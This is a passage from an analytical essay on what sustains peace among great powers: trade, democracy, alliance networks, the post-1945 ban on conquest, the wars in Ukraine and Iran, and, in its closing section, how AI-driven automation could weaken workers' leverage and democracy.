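The pairs are also not independent, because a single crisis can put many of them at war. According to Jackson and Nei (2014), in *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade*, 40 percent of the wars between states from 1823 to 2003 involved more than two countries. Oneal and Russett included only the first year of each world war, mainly because the trade data are so incomplete. Their results are therefore mostly about smaller conflicts.

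### How much difference would an effect of this size make?

Oneal and Russett started with two neighbouring minor powers that had no alliance, no recent fatal disputes, and low levels of trade, democracy and shared membership of international organisations. The chance of a fatal dispute between these states was 0.86 percent a year. Oneal and Russett then raised trade, democracy and shared membership each from the 10th to the 90th percentile for neighbouring states. More trade cut the risk by 32 percent, to 0.58 percent a year.

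The table applies these percentage cuts to a 2 percent yearly chance of great-power war, the rate implied by two such wars a century.

| Factor raised | Cut in risk | Yearly chance of war | Chance of war in 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 2.00% | 80% |
| Trade | 32% | 1.36% | 67% |
| Shared organisations | 43% | 1.14% | 60% |
| Democracy | 86% | 0.28% | 20% |
| All three | 95% | 0.10% | 8% |

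With more trade alone, war within 80 years would still be twice as likely as peace. An even chance of peace would require cutting the annual risk of war by about 57 percent. These figures are only illustrative, since they assume that whatever reduces fatal disputes between small neighbours would reduce the risk of war among all the great powers by the same proportion.

The 90th percentile for trade is also only 1.25 percent of GDP. American goods trade with China was about 2 percent of US GDP in 2024, which is above the range the estimate covers.

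A more recent estimate of trade's effect is considerably larger. A paper by Ling Feng, Qiuyue Huang, Zhiyuan Li and Christopher Meissner finds that doubling the trade between two countries lowers their chance of military conflict by roughly 30 percent, according to *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, from the Washington research institute CSIS. If every doubling had that effect, three doublings would lower the risk by about 66 percent, and halving trade would raise it by about 43 percent. The tariffs of 2025 and 2026 could then be noticeably raising the risk of conflict between the United States and China.

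The evidence for organisations is less consistent. In a book from the same year as their paper, Russett and Oneal put the effect of organisations at 24 percent and trade at 43 percent, so which matters more depends on the method. According to Oneal and Russett, Scott Bennett and Allan Stam ran twelve versions of the analysis and found that democracy was statistically significant in all twelve, trade in nine and organisations in none. Oneal and Russett reply that this was partly because the tests included pairs of states too far apart to have much reason to fight. A simple count of memberships also gives a minor technical commission the same weight as the United Nations, so it may miss an effect that only strong organisations have.

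### The democratic peace

The democratic peace is the claim that democracies rarely fight one another, though they often go to war with other states, as the United States did in Vietnam and Iraq. This pattern is much better established than either of two proposed explanations for it. One is that democratic leaders need public consent and are used to settling disputes by compromise. The other is that open debate makes it easier for each side to tell whether the other is bluffing.

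Imai and Lo (2021), in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, asked how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain away the link between democracy and peace. They found that it would have to be 47 times as common among pairs of democracies as among other pairs. The statistician Jerome Cornfield and colleagues made a similar argument about smoking in 1959, after some sceptics suggested that a gene made people both smoke and get lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, so a gene that explained the whole difference would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. Imai and Lo describe the link between democracy and peace as at least five times as robust as the one between smoking and lung cancer.

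The exact number is less certain than the general conclusion, because conflicts between democracies are so rare that reclassifying a few could change the number a lot. The Kargil war of 1999, for example, is hard to classify. India and Pakistan both had elected governments, but Pakistan's army planned the operation, and historians dispute how much the prime minister knew. Oneal and Russett's estimate, which already allows for trade, distance and relative strength, implies that any remaining hidden cause would have to be only about seven times as common, though that is still a demanding requirement.

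Erik Gartzke argued in "The Capitalist Peace" (2007) that markets produce the peace usually credited to democracy. Rich economies gain little from seizing land. Open financial markets also make threats more believable, because a leader who threatens war drives away investors, and a bluffer would be less willing to lose them. When Gartzke added measures of economic development, financial openness and shared interests to the regression, the effect of democracy was no longer significant. Allan Dafoe reanalysed the data in 2011 and reported that the effect returned after he corrected the statistical method. Imai and Lo's result also counts against Gartzke, since open financial markets are more common among democracies but probably not 47 times as common. The two explanations may still be connected, as Mousseau, Hegre and Oneal note research in *How the Wealth of Nations Conditions the Liberal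 Peace* (2003) suggesting that democracy and trade may bring peace only to countries that are rich enough.

Even if the democratic peace is entirely real, it cannot explain the Long Peace. During most of the Cold War there were five great powers, and two of them, the Soviet Union and China, were not democracies. Only three of the ten pairs were therefore democratic, and the countries in those pairs, the United States, Britain and France, were already allies. Today, ten of the 21 pairs of great powers are democratic. The other eleven include every pair that seems at all likely to go to war.

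### Trade and networks of alliances

Studies of pairs of states provide little evidence about how alliances deter outsiders. Oneal and Russett found that allies were about as likely as other states to have a fatal dispute with each other, and concluded that expanding NATO was not the best way to secure peace in central Europe. But their test measured only whether allies fought each other, and NATO's main purpose was to stop the Soviet Union from attacking its members.

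Jackson and Nei therefore modelled whole networks of alliances. In their model, a country can attack together with any of its allies, and the victim fights alongside those of its own allies that haven't joined the attack. The stronger side wins, after an adjustment for any advantage of attack or defence. Alliances cost a little to maintain. A network is stable if it meets three conditions:

1. Nobody can attack any country successfully.
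2. No two countries could make a successful attack possible by forming a new alliance.
3. No country has an alliance that it could safely drop.

Without trade, no network containing any alliances meets all three. For example, suppose five countries form a ring, each allied with its two neighbours. Country 3 is allied with 2 and 4. If it also forms an alliance with 5, it can lead all three against country 1, whose only allies were 2 and 5. Country 1 is then safe only if it can hold off the other four alone. But if it can, it doesn't need its alliances and will drop them to save the cost, so the ring is unstable either way.

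Trade makes a network of alliances more stable in two ways. Countries keep profitable relationships even when they don't need them for defence, so each has more allies to protect it. They also lose trade if they attack a partner. In the simplest version of the model, all countries are equally strong, each has *d* trading allies, and an attack on a partner costs more in lost trade than it gains. The network is then stable if defending multiplies a country's strength by at least (*d* + 1)/(*d* − 1). Defence must be twice as effective as attack if each country has three partners, but only 22 percent more effective if each has ten.

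The historical record broadly fits the model.

| | Before 1950 | After 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| Alliances per country | 2.5 | 10.5 |
| Chance that an alliance survives five years | 70% | 95% |
| Wars per pair of countries per year | 0.00059 | 0.00006 |
| Wars per country per year (divided at 1960) | 0.012 | 0.004 |

The tenfold fall in wars per pair is misleading, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of countries. There were 75 states in 1950 and 192 in 2003, so the number of pairs rose from 2,775 to 18,336. Many of the new pairs, such as Fiji and Bolivia, had neither a reason nor the means to fight. The fall per country, which was about threefold, is a better measure.

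Trade is also a doubtful cause of the fall in wars. World exports were 11.9 percent of output in 1913, 7.1 percent in 1950 and 11.7 percent in 1973, so wars became rarer while trade was still below its 1913 level. NATO was also founded before trade had recovered, in 1949. The number of trading partners may matter more than the amount of trade. According to Pacific Standard's *War and Peace … and International Trade*, the average country had about three partners in 1870 and later had between 17 and 34, depending on the definition.

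In Jackson and Nei's data for 1950 to 2000, each extra partner was associated with roughly 8 percent lower odds of being at war. The estimate was only weakly significant, and was no longer significant when they controlled for lasting differences between countries. Their model shows how trade could hold alliances together, but the data don't establish that it did.

The model also implies that nuclear weapons alone can't produce a stable network of alliances. If every country could defend itself with nuclear weapons, none would need allies. This doesn't contradict the case for nuclear deterrence, which is about whether states fight, not whether they have allies.

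### When trade causes conflict

Katherine Barbieri found in a 1996 study that trade could make conflict more likely. According to Jackson and Nei's summary of her results, between 1870 and 1938 low to moderate economic dependence sometimes went with less military conflict, but high dependence could go with more. Close trading partners have more to argue about, and a country that depends on another for essential goods may fear being cut off.

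Barbieri disagrees with Oneal and Russett partly because they measure trade differently. Barbieri looked at a partner's share of a country's total trade, while Oneal and Russett compared trade with GDP. A nearly closed economy that trades 2 percent of its GDP, all of it with one neighbour, looks completely dependent on that neighbour by the first measure but only modestly dependent by the second. Russett and Oneal (1999) replied to Barbieri's later work in *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications*. Using data from 1950 to 1992, they still found that trade reduced conflict.

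The rules governing trade may also matter. *Militarism and globalization* lists Barbieri's work among studies that found trade between great powers aggravated their rivalries when governments discriminated against outsiders. The trading system became more open later. If that explains the difference, trade reduces conflict only under the right institutions, which supports the institutional view of the peace. But this explanation would not account for the war in 1914, which came despite Britain's free trade.

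Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig found that between 1950 and 2000, pairs of countries that traded more with each other had fewer military disputes, but pairs that traded more with the rest of the world had more. A likely reason is that losing one trading partner does less harm to a country that has many others. Jackson and Nei, however, expect additional partners to make a country safer because they will help to defend it. Both effects could exist, so the growth of world trade has a much less certain effect on peace than the growth of trade between two rivals.

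Dale Copeland argues that leaders respond mainly to the trade they expect in future. A country that depends heavily on trade has good reason to keep the peace while it expects that trade to continue. If it expects to lose its supplies, it may decide to fight while it still can. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States until the summer of 1941, when the United States cut off the supply. Japan attacked in December.

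Oneal and Russett tested this by comparing three pairs of states with the same final level of trade, 1.25 percent of GDP. The yearly risk of a fatal dispute was 0.58 percent if trade had been steady for seven years, 0.61 percent if it had risen from zero, and 0.55 percent if it had fallen from 2.5 percent. They concluded that expectations hardly matter, because otherwise the pair with falling trade should have had the highest risk. But that pair also had the most trade over the seven years, and the pair with rising trade had the least. This difference could explain the results by itself, but it could also have hidden a modest effect of expectations. Past trends are also a poor guide to expectations, since seven years of trade figures would not have shown that the oil embargo was coming. Copeland's theory therefore remains plausible, and it suggests that unpredictable tariffs could be dangerous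 even while trade is growing.

### If democracy keeps declining

*Democracy Report 2026*, the annual report of Sweden's V-Dem Institute (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), counted 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. It found 44 countries becoming more autocratic and 18 becoming more democratic, compared with 12 and 27 in 2005. About 74 percent of the world's people now live in autocracies, though India, whose classification is disputed, accounts for about 18 of those 74 percentage points.

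The size of the decline depends on how countries are weighted. V-Dem's index has fallen from its peak by 10 percent when every country counts equally, by 30 percent when countries are weighted by population, and by over 36 percent when they are weighted by the size of their economies. The United States is a major reason for the recent fall in the economy-weighted index. For the first time in more than 50 years, V-Dem does not classify it as a liberal democracy, although its elections have so far remained largely unaffected.

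Other organisations also report a decline. Freedom House's *The Growing Shadow of Autocracy* (2026) reports that global freedom fell for the twentieth year in a row. International IDEA's *The Global State of Democracy 2026* (2026) finds that more countries declined than improved for the eleventh year in a row, but that 81 percent of its indicators did not change. Staffan Lindberg, V-Dem's founding director, thinks the present decline is much slower and usually less violent than those of the twentieth century, according to Re: Russia.

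If the decline continues, the number of democratic pairs will fall faster than the number of democracies. The current 87 democracies form 3,741 pairs. If 20 of them became autocracies, a loss of 23 percent, 2,211 pairs would remain, or 41 percent fewer. In their baseline comparison, Oneal and Russett put the yearly risk of a fatal dispute at 0.12 percent for two established democracies, and at 0.69 percent if one had become an autocracy within the previous five years. The danger may be greatest before a country becomes fully autocratic, since International IDEA finds the highest risk of conflict, within and between states, in countries that are neither autocracies nor secure democracies.

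For the great powers, the predictions are less alarming. Because Oneal and Russett score each pair by its less democratic member, a weaker American democracy would not change the predicted risk of conflict with China. If the United States became an autocracy, four of the ten democratic pairs would lose the protection of shared democracy, but a sevenfold increase in a yearly risk of, say, 1 in 100,000 would still leave it below 1 in 10,000. A more serious danger is that Germany and Japan might stop trusting the American promise to defend them. Studies of pairs would miss how this affects Russia and China, because the alliance that deters each of them is between two other countries.

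## The bar on conquest since 1945

The effect of the ban on taking territory by force is easier to test than that of trade or democracy, because governments wrote the ban down on known dates and conquests show up on maps. Trade and democracy spread gradually, so it is hard to say when their effect on peace should have begun. Conquest has become much rarer since 1945, and hardly any country has disappeared through it. Scholars disagree about how much of this decline the ban caused, and Russia is now defying the ban by trying to keep a large part of Ukraine.

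### From the 1928 pact to the UN Charter

In the nineteenth century, a government that won territory in a war normally acquired legal title to it. Germany took Alsace and part of Lorraine from France in 1871, and other governments treated the new border as valid. Some restraints existed even then. In the 1820s, the new states of Latin America adopted the principle of keeping the boundaries of the colonies they replaced, and the European powers did not fight one another over colonial territory between 1815 and 1914.

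After the First World War, members of the League of Nations promised to respect one another's territory. In August 1928, 15 governments, including those of Germany, Italy and Japan, signed the Kellogg–Briand Pact, which renounced war as an instrument of national policy. More than 60 states eventually joined, but the pact had no means of enforcement, and Japan seized Manchuria in 1931. In January 1932 the American secretary of state, Henry Stimson, announced that the United States would not recognise territorial changes that violated the pact. The League soon took the same position.

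The UN Charter of 1945 bars its members from using or threatening force against another state's territory or political independence. *Contingent sovereignty* (2012) names the preservation of existing borders as one of three central principles of the postwar system, along with the equality of states and their control over their domestic affairs. The Charter also lets the Security Council impose sanctions or authorise war against an aggressor. But each of the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can veto these measures, so the Council cannot act against any of them.

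When the Council does nothing, non-recognition is often the only penalty, and it works slowly if at all. The United States never recognised the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states in 1940, and they regained their independence 51 years later. Indonesia invaded East Timor in 1975 and left in 1999. Turkish troops have been in northern Cyprus since 1974, and only Turkey recognises the state there. Non-recognition preserved the old claim in each case, in case the occupier weakened or changed its mind, but it did not drive out any of these armies.

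### Before and after 1945

*The Territorial Integrity Norm* (Zacher 2001) finds that the use of force to change borders "markedly declined" in the second half of the twentieth century. Two later books reach the same conclusion using different measures. Tanisha Fazal's *State Death* (2007) studies countries that ceased to exist, and *The Internationalists* (2017), by the legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro, counts conquests and measures the land they transferred.

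| Measure | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Share of territorial wars that changed a border (Zacher) | About 80% (1648–1945) | About 30% (1946–2000) |
| Conquests per year (Hathaway and Shapiro) | 1.21 (1816–1928) | 0.26 (from 1948) |
| Land conquered per year (Hathaway and Shapiro) | 295,000 km² | 15,000 km² |
| Yearly chance that a state suffers a conquest (Hathaway and Shapiro) | 1.33% | 0.17% |
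| States that disappeared (Fazal) | One every three years (1816–1945) | Very few |

At the earlier rate, a typical state could expect to lose land to conquest about once every 75 years, compared with about once every 590 years at the later rate. The average conquest also shrank, from about 244,000 square kilometres to 58,000. If states had kept disappearing at the old pace, about 27 would have disappeared since 1945. The clearest cases of states that did disappear by force are South Vietnam in 1975 and Kuwait, which was gone for seven months.

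Hathaway and Shapiro credit the 1928 pact with the change, but their comparison leaves out the years from 1929 to 1947, when the pact was in force and Germany, Italy and Japan made some of the largest conquests in history. They reply, correctly, that the victors undid most of these conquests after the war, but it took the Allied armies to do it. The Soviet Union kept the Baltic states and parts of Poland, Finland, Germany and Japan. The pact may help explain why the other victors gave so much land back, but a written ban wasn't enough to stop conquest.

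Other changes at about the same time as the Charter may also help explain the decline in conquest. The United States became the strongest power, had no further territorial ambitions and usually preferred borders to stay where they were. Nuclear weapons made large wars more dangerous. Land also mattered less to national wealth, as Azar Gat argues, and countries that are richer or depend less on natural resources are less likely to claim their neighbours' territory. If economic change explains most of the decline, conquest should stay rare even if the institutions fail. The sharp fall after 1945 fits a political cause better, since economies changed more gradually, but the timing doesn't show whether the ban, American power or nuclear weapons caused it.

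### Small, quick seizures

Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, disputes that the ban had much effect. Using a more complete list of attempted conquests, he finds that attempts to conquer whole countries became rare, but attempts to take parts of them remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised. Before 1945, attackers often started a war and then occupied a large area. Since then, they have more often seized a small area and tried to avoid a war. They increasingly choose places with few inhabitants and no garrison, where the owner is less likely to fight.

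Zacher's 80 and 30 percent are shares of territorial wars, so they leave out land seized without a war. Altman finds that seizures of small, lightly defended places have not declined. If governments had come to regard all conquest as illegitimate, these should have become rarer too. He concludes that the risk of war is what restrains states, and that conquest changed because war declined, rather than the reverse.

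One good reply is that many of the small seizures involve islands or border strips whose ownership was already in dispute. Both governments can say they are defending their own land, so the ban does not clearly apply. Another is that a rule can prevent serious violations while failing to prevent minor ones. States that have signed treaties protecting borders seem to have more low-level conflict over territory than other states, but less severe conflict. This explanation fits Altman's data as well as the explanation that states simply fear war. But his findings do rule out the idea that the ban made borders inviolable.

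Seizures of this kind can also lead to war. When Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands in 1982, it did not expect Britain to fight for them. The islands had about 1,800 inhabitants and a few dozen British marines, and the war that followed killed about 900 people. China took control of Scarborough Shoal from the Philippines in 2012 without firing a shot. The Straits Times describes Chinese coastguard ships ramming other vessels and firing water cannon in the South China Sea, and militia boats swarming around disputed reefs, all below the level of armed conflict. The United States has a defence treaty with the Philippines, so a miscalculation there could draw a second great power into a conflict.

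### Kuwait and Ukraine

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, overran it within about two days and soon annexed it. The Security Council demanded a withdrawal the same day, imposed a trade embargo four days later, and declared the annexation void on 9 August. In November it authorised UN members to use force if Iraq had not left by 15 January 1991. The United States then led a coalition of more than 30 countries, which bombed Iraqi forces for five weeks and drove them out of Kuwait in a ground campaign of about 100 hours. The coalition did not advance to Baghdad. Iraq accepted the old border in 1994.

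The ban gave countries as different as Britain, Egypt and Syria a common reason to send troops, but conditions for enforcing it were also unusually favourable. The Soviet Union, which had long armed Iraq, voted for the use of force, and China abstained. Iraq had no nuclear weapons. With Kuwait it controlled about a fifth of the world's known oil reserves, and its army stood on the border of Saudi Arabia, which had even larger reserves. Several governments would have wanted Iraq out of Kuwait even without the Charter's ban.

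Almost all of these conditions were missing in Ukraine. Russian soldiers without insignia seized Crimea in February 2014, and Russia annexed it in March with very little bloodshed. In 1994, when Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil, Russia had promised to respect Ukraine's borders. Like the small seizures Altman describes, the operation was quick and meant to avoid a war, but Crimea had about two million inhabitants and thousands of Ukrainian troops. Western governments responded with limited sanctions, and Europe kept buying Russian gas.

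Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was an older type of conquest, which started with a war and aimed to take the capital. Russia announced the annexation of four more provinces that September, though it did not control all of them. Western countries sent weapons and money and froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves, but they did not send combat troops, largely for fear of nuclear war. Ukraine won back about half of the newly occupied land in 2022. At the end of 2025 Russia held roughly a fifth of the country, including Crimea. That is about 115,000 square kilometres, or nearly eight years of conquest at the average postwar rate.

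| | Kuwait | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Iraq, without nuclear weapons | Russia, with thousands of warheads |
| Security Council | Authorised force | Blocked by Russia's veto |
| Foreign help | About 700,000 coalition troops | Weapons, money and sanctions |
| Result | Iraq expelled after seven months | Russia still holds about a fifth of the country |

Votes in the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, give a rough idea of support for the rule. In March 2014, 100 countries voted to reject the change in Crimea's status and 11 voted against. In October 2022, 143 condemned Russia's new annexations in Ukraine and 5 voted against. In February 2025, a resolution reaffirming Ukraine's territorial integrity got only 93 votes, with 18 against. The texts differed, and some countries may have wanted to make room for peace talks, but the United States, which had done most to enforce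 the rule in 1991, changed sides and voted with Russia against the 2025 resolution.

### The talks in Abu Dhabi

The war is now in its fifth year, with no settlement. The outline of a new American peace plan became public in October 2026. According to Meduza's *The U.S. proposes a demilitarized zone in Donbas* (2026), which cites The Economist, the plan would create a demilitarised zone in Donbas, the region of eastern Ukraine that includes Donetsk. Ukraine would give up its bid to join NATO but would receive investment and membership of the European Union, and Russia would get some relief from sanctions.

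Russian, Ukrainian and American negotiators met in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November. *Day one in Abu Dhabi* (Zoria, 2026) reported as the talks opened that Russia still demanded the rest of Donetsk province, which Ukraine refuses to cede. According to Meduza's *Russia–Ukraine peace talks conclude in Abu Dhabi with prisoner exchange agreement* (2026), the two sides agreed in principle to a large prisoner exchange but made no breakthrough on territory. The American envoy Jared Kushner reported "significant progress" on security guarantees for Ukraine. The Ukrainian side suggested that a deal was possible by the New Year, but the head of the Russian delegation said that "every inch of our land" would return to Russia.

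Both the form of a settlement in Ukraine and the amount of land Russia keeps matter for the rule against conquest. If the fighting stopped along the front line and other governments still regarded the occupied land as Ukrainian, Russia's position would be roughly like Turkey's in Cyprus. Formal recognition of Russia's claims would weaken the rule much more, especially if it came from the United States. President Trump has already recognised Israel's annexation of the Golan Heights, in 2019, and Morocco's claim to Western Sahara, in 2020. Neither decision led to a wave of conquests, but both territories have far fewer people than the land Russia claims, and neither belonged to a country fighting to get it back with Western weapons.

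### How a recognised gain could spread

A Russian gain could make further conquests more likely by changing the balance of power. Captured land can provide resources, people or better positions for the next attack. In Europe between 1490 and 1790, states that had grown through war were much more likely to grow again. The part of Donetsk that Ukraine still holds contains some of its strongest fortifications, so giving it up would make the land behind it easier to invade. Other states may join in, as Hungary and Italy joined Germany in the Second World War, or seize land to keep a rival from getting it, which is partly why the Soviet Union occupied the Baltic states. These risks depend on how much the conqueror wants. A government that wanted only one province might stop after taking it, but Vladimir Putin has questioned whether the states that emerged from the Soviet Union are legitimate.

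Russia's gain in Ukraine would also affect what other governments expect the United States to do. States make more territorial claims when the leading powers are weak or distracted. If Washington accepted the loss of Ukrainian land and refused to guarantee the rest, its promises to other European countries would look less reliable. This inference gets weaker with distance, though. Abandoning Ukraine would be weak evidence of whether the United States would defend Guyana, two-thirds of which Venezuela has long claimed. It could even strengthen deterrence in East Asia if the United States moved the freed forces there.

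Finally, a successful conquest could make the next one seem more acceptable. In a survey experiment, Chinese respondents who were reminded of the invasion of Ukraine were more likely to say that force against Taiwan would be morally justified. But a violation can also lead people to defend a rule more firmly, as many governments did in 2022. That is less likely when the leader of the rule's main sponsor, the United States, has talked of annexing Canada and Greenland, as President Trump did in 2025.

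### Why most borders would probably hold

Most governments apparently don't want their neighbours' land, so these dangers are less serious than they would be if only the ban held them back. In 2025, about 80 percent of neighbouring pairs of states had either never had a territorial dispute or had settled their last one at least 20 years earlier. Another 6 percent had settled one more recently, and 7 percent had an open claim that neither side had backed with military threats or force for two decades. The remaining 7 percent, or 24 pairs, had an active dispute that had recently involved military threats or force.

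Borders also become more stable with age. People on each side learn whose police, courts and taxes apply to them, firms invest on the assumption that this won't change, and both governments lose something if they reopen the question. New disputes are extremely rare between neighbours that have gone 20 years without one. Regional arrangements help too. No settled border in Latin America came back into dispute during the Second World War, when conquest was rampant elsewhere. In Africa, newly independent governments agreed to keep the colonial borders because nearly every country had minorities who might want to leave or join a neighbour. They did not need the United States to enforce the agreement.

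This is good evidence against a general return to nineteenth-century conquest, but weaker evidence against a great-power war. The disputes most likely to cause one, over Taiwan and the islands off China's coast, are old and unsettled, and the parties are heavily armed. A war over Taiwan could be catastrophic even if no land border changed anywhere in the world.

### War between states is becoming more common

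*Conflict Trends* (Rustad 2026), the annual report of the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), counts 65 conflicts in 35 countries in 2025, six more than in any earlier year. *UCDP* (2026), a summary by the Uppsala University researchers who compile the data, reports that conflicts between states rose from two in 2023 to eight in 2025. It classifies 13 of the 65 conflicts as wars, meaning that each killed at least 1,000 people in battle that year.

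PRIO describes all of the year's roughly 245,000 deaths as battle-related, up from 188,000 in 2024, but the total includes massacres. About 153,000 people died in conflicts involving a state and 14,500 in fighting between other armed groups. Armed groups and governments deliberately killed some 76,500 civilians, mostly in Sudan, compared with about 14,200 the year before. This rise accounts for the entire increase in the total. Deaths in conflicts involving a state fell slightly from 2024, but more people died in such conflicts in the past five years than in the previous twenty.

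The number of conflicts between states depends on the definition. The Uppsala data include any that killed at least 25 people in battle in a year, so a border clash between Thailand and Cambodia counts as much as the war in Ukraine, which killed at least 94,700 people in 2025 and caused 62 percent of the world's battle deaths. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Global trends in armed conflict* reports six conflicts between states in 2025, up from three in 2024, and a fall in total deaths of about 4 percent, to 238,000. The Uppsala data also show that the number of conflicts between states doubled, which is worrying even from a low base.

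SIPRI also says that the norm against conquest is "under severe strain". Its list of conflicts between states only partly supports this. Russia's war is a war of conquest, and Rwanda's involvement in eastern Congo comes close. But India and Pakistan did not try to take large areas from each other in 2025, and Israel and Iran, which do not share a border, were not fighting over land. The wider ban on using force seems to be weakening faster than the narrower ban on keeping territory taken by force.

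### The war between the United States and Iran

The largest new war of 2026 is of this kind. On 28 February the United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran, with the stated aims of bringing down its government and destroying its nuclear and missile programmes, according to the House of Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026* (2026). The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired back at Israel, American bases and neighbouring states. Its ally Hezbollah attacked Israel from Lebanon, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz largely stopped, according to the House of Commons Library's *Iran in 2026* (2026).

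Pakistan mediated a conditional ceasefire in April and announced a peace agreement on 14 June, which lasted two weeks. According to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*, the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships in the strait and retaliated. In July President Trump declared the ceasefire over but said that talks would continue (Holland and Alashray, 2026, *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over*). By 30 November those talks had stalled. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) describes an American blockade of Iranian ports, Iranian attacks on shipping, and continuing strikes by both sides, though less intense than in the spring.

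The United States has not tried to annex Iranian land, so the war leaves the bar on conquest formally intact. But the Charter protects a state's political independence in the same sentence as its territory, and strong states have violated other states' independence far more often. The Soviet Union did so in Hungary in 1956, and the United States in Panama in 1989 and Iraq in 2003. Fazal argues that once conquest became unacceptable, states that wanted to control a country had more reason to replace its government and leave its borders alone.

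### Is this a world war?

Neither the war in Ukraine nor the war with Iran is a great-power war, because great-power forces are fighting on only one side of each. Ukraine and Iran are not on any standard list of great powers. Ukraine kills Russian soldiers with American and European weapons, but American and European armies have not joined the fighting, and neither Russia nor China has gone to war for Iran. By the definition that applies to Korea, only sustained direct combat between great powers' forces, such as those of Russia and the United States, would end the Long Peace.

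Many commentators nevertheless speak of a third world war, because the conflicts are widespread and increasingly connected. North Korean troops have fought for Russia in Europe, and the war in the Middle East uses up American munitions that might be needed in Asia. *Stop declaring World War III*, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, replies that wars spanning several continents were common long before 1914. The two world wars stood out because they took over the societies that fought them so completely. The United States spent about 40 percent of its output on the military in 1944, while even Russia now spends less than a tenth. The major powers also still have separate aims in separate wars, with no common enemy to unite each side.

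The Lowy Institute prefers a comparison with the Seven Years' War of 1756 to 1763, in which overlapping contests in Europe, the Americas, Africa and India affected one another without having a single cause. Today's wars are connected in a similar way, but in the Seven Years' War, Britain, France, Prussia, Austria and Russia fought one another directly. Today's great powers could end up doing the same, because each war creates more places where their forces could meet by accident and leaves the United States with fewer weapons to deter the next one.

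## Automation by AI and the political power of workers

The postwar order also depended on bargains within countries. In Western Europe, for example, workers accepted wage restraint in return for investment and welfare benefits. Workers had influence partly because they could vote and partly because factories, railways and tax offices could not run without them. If AI could do most of their work, strikes would cause little disruption. Several writers argue that democracy could then fail even in rich countries, without a depression or invasion. If it did, democratic great powers would also lose whatever protection from war with each other their shared democracy gives them.

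### Is democracy a fad?

Ben Garfinkel, who studies the governance of AI, set out the argument in a 2021 essay called "Is Democracy a Fad?". It has four steps:

1. Democracy is rare. States have existed for about 5,000 years, and until the past two centuries nearly all of them were dictatorships.
2. Social trends often reverse after a century or two. Some small Greek states were close to democratic for a couple of hundred years, and then democracy there died out.
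3. Industrial economies made democracy cheaper for elites to accept and riskier for them to refuse.
4. Automation could reverse those economic changes.

Garfinkel estimated a chance of about four in five that, if people and states still exist a thousand years from now, a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies. A rule of thumb from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott gives a similar answer. If we observe something at a random point in its life, and it has lasted *T* years so far, the chance that it lasts at least another *t* years is *T*/(*T* + *t*). A democratic era that is 200 years old therefore has a one in six chance of lasting another thousand years, but a 71 percent chance of lasting another 80, so the rarity of democracy in the past gives little reason to expect it to end this century. The case that it could end sooner depends on the third and fourth steps.

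The third step comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In a farming society the elite's wealth is mostly land, which voters can easily divide up and owners cannot move. A factory is worth much less in pieces, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Industrialists also gain from some things voters want, such as free schools, because they need educated workers. Refusing to share power becomes more dangerous as people crowd into cities, mass armies give commoners weapons, and long supply chains let a strike in one place stop production in many others.

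If machines did nearly all the work, educating the public would no longer raise profits, and strikes and resistance to conscription would no longer hurt elites. Machines might put down protests too. Elites would also have more to lose from elections, because people who lived on welfare payments would probably vote for much more redistribution.

The history that political scientist Carles Boix gives in *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism* (2023) only partly fits the third step. According to Boix, British factories relied on unskilled workers in the early nineteenth century, but full democracy remained out of the question, and labour's share of national income fell from around 60 percent in 1800 to 45 percent by 1845. As late as 1914, only about a fifth of independent states had competitive elections in which all men could vote. In Boix's account, democracy became easier to sustain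 after electricity and the assembly line had raised demand for semiskilled workers, whose rising wages narrowed the gap between rich and poor. So being needed was not enough to win workers the vote, though it probably helped more once they were also harder to replace.

### When does an elite concede?

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, and under democracy the majority votes to take 20 of them from the elite. The elite could instead rule by force, but they would have to spend 5 units on police and soldiers and would lose half of whatever workers produce, because some workers would strike, work slowly or leave.

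| Workers produce | Cost of democracy to the elite | Cost of repression | What the elite does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 5 + 30 = 35 | Concedes |
| 30 | 20 | 5 + 15 = 20 | Could do either |
| 10 | 20 | 5 + 5 = 10 | Represses |

The elite wants the same things in every row, and only the amount it would lose through repression changes. It would switch to repression much sooner if voters demanded more. If they demanded 40 units, it would switch as soon as workers produced less than 70.

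The example assumes that rulers act only on material interest. If they would also give up 11 units to avoid the shame of ruling by force, or the risk of prison if they failed, they would still concede in the last row. The example also assumes that the elite acts together, although some rich people would side with the democrats, and that the AI systems do what the elite tells them.

The most doubtful assumption is that the elite can make its choice again each year. In an existing democracy, it would first have to defeat the courts, the parties and the elected government, so conditions that would prevent a new democracy from forming may not be enough to end an existing one. If defeating them cost another 15 units, repression would cost 25 even after automation, and democracy would survive.

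German history supports the idea that workers have less political power when they are easier to replace. In March 1920, rebel troops seized Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, chancellor. Millions of workers went on strike, senior civil servants refused to cooperate, and the coup collapsed within days. In July 1932, Chancellor Franz von Papen used an emergency decree to remove the elected government of Prussia, by far the largest German state. Union and Social Democratic leaders decided against a general strike, partly because more than five million people were out of work and could have taken the strikers' jobs. Papen also had the support of the president and the army, so unemployment was not the only difference from 1920. Still, the slump seems to have weakened workers' political power for a few years, and automation might weaken it permanently.

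### Losing influence without a coup

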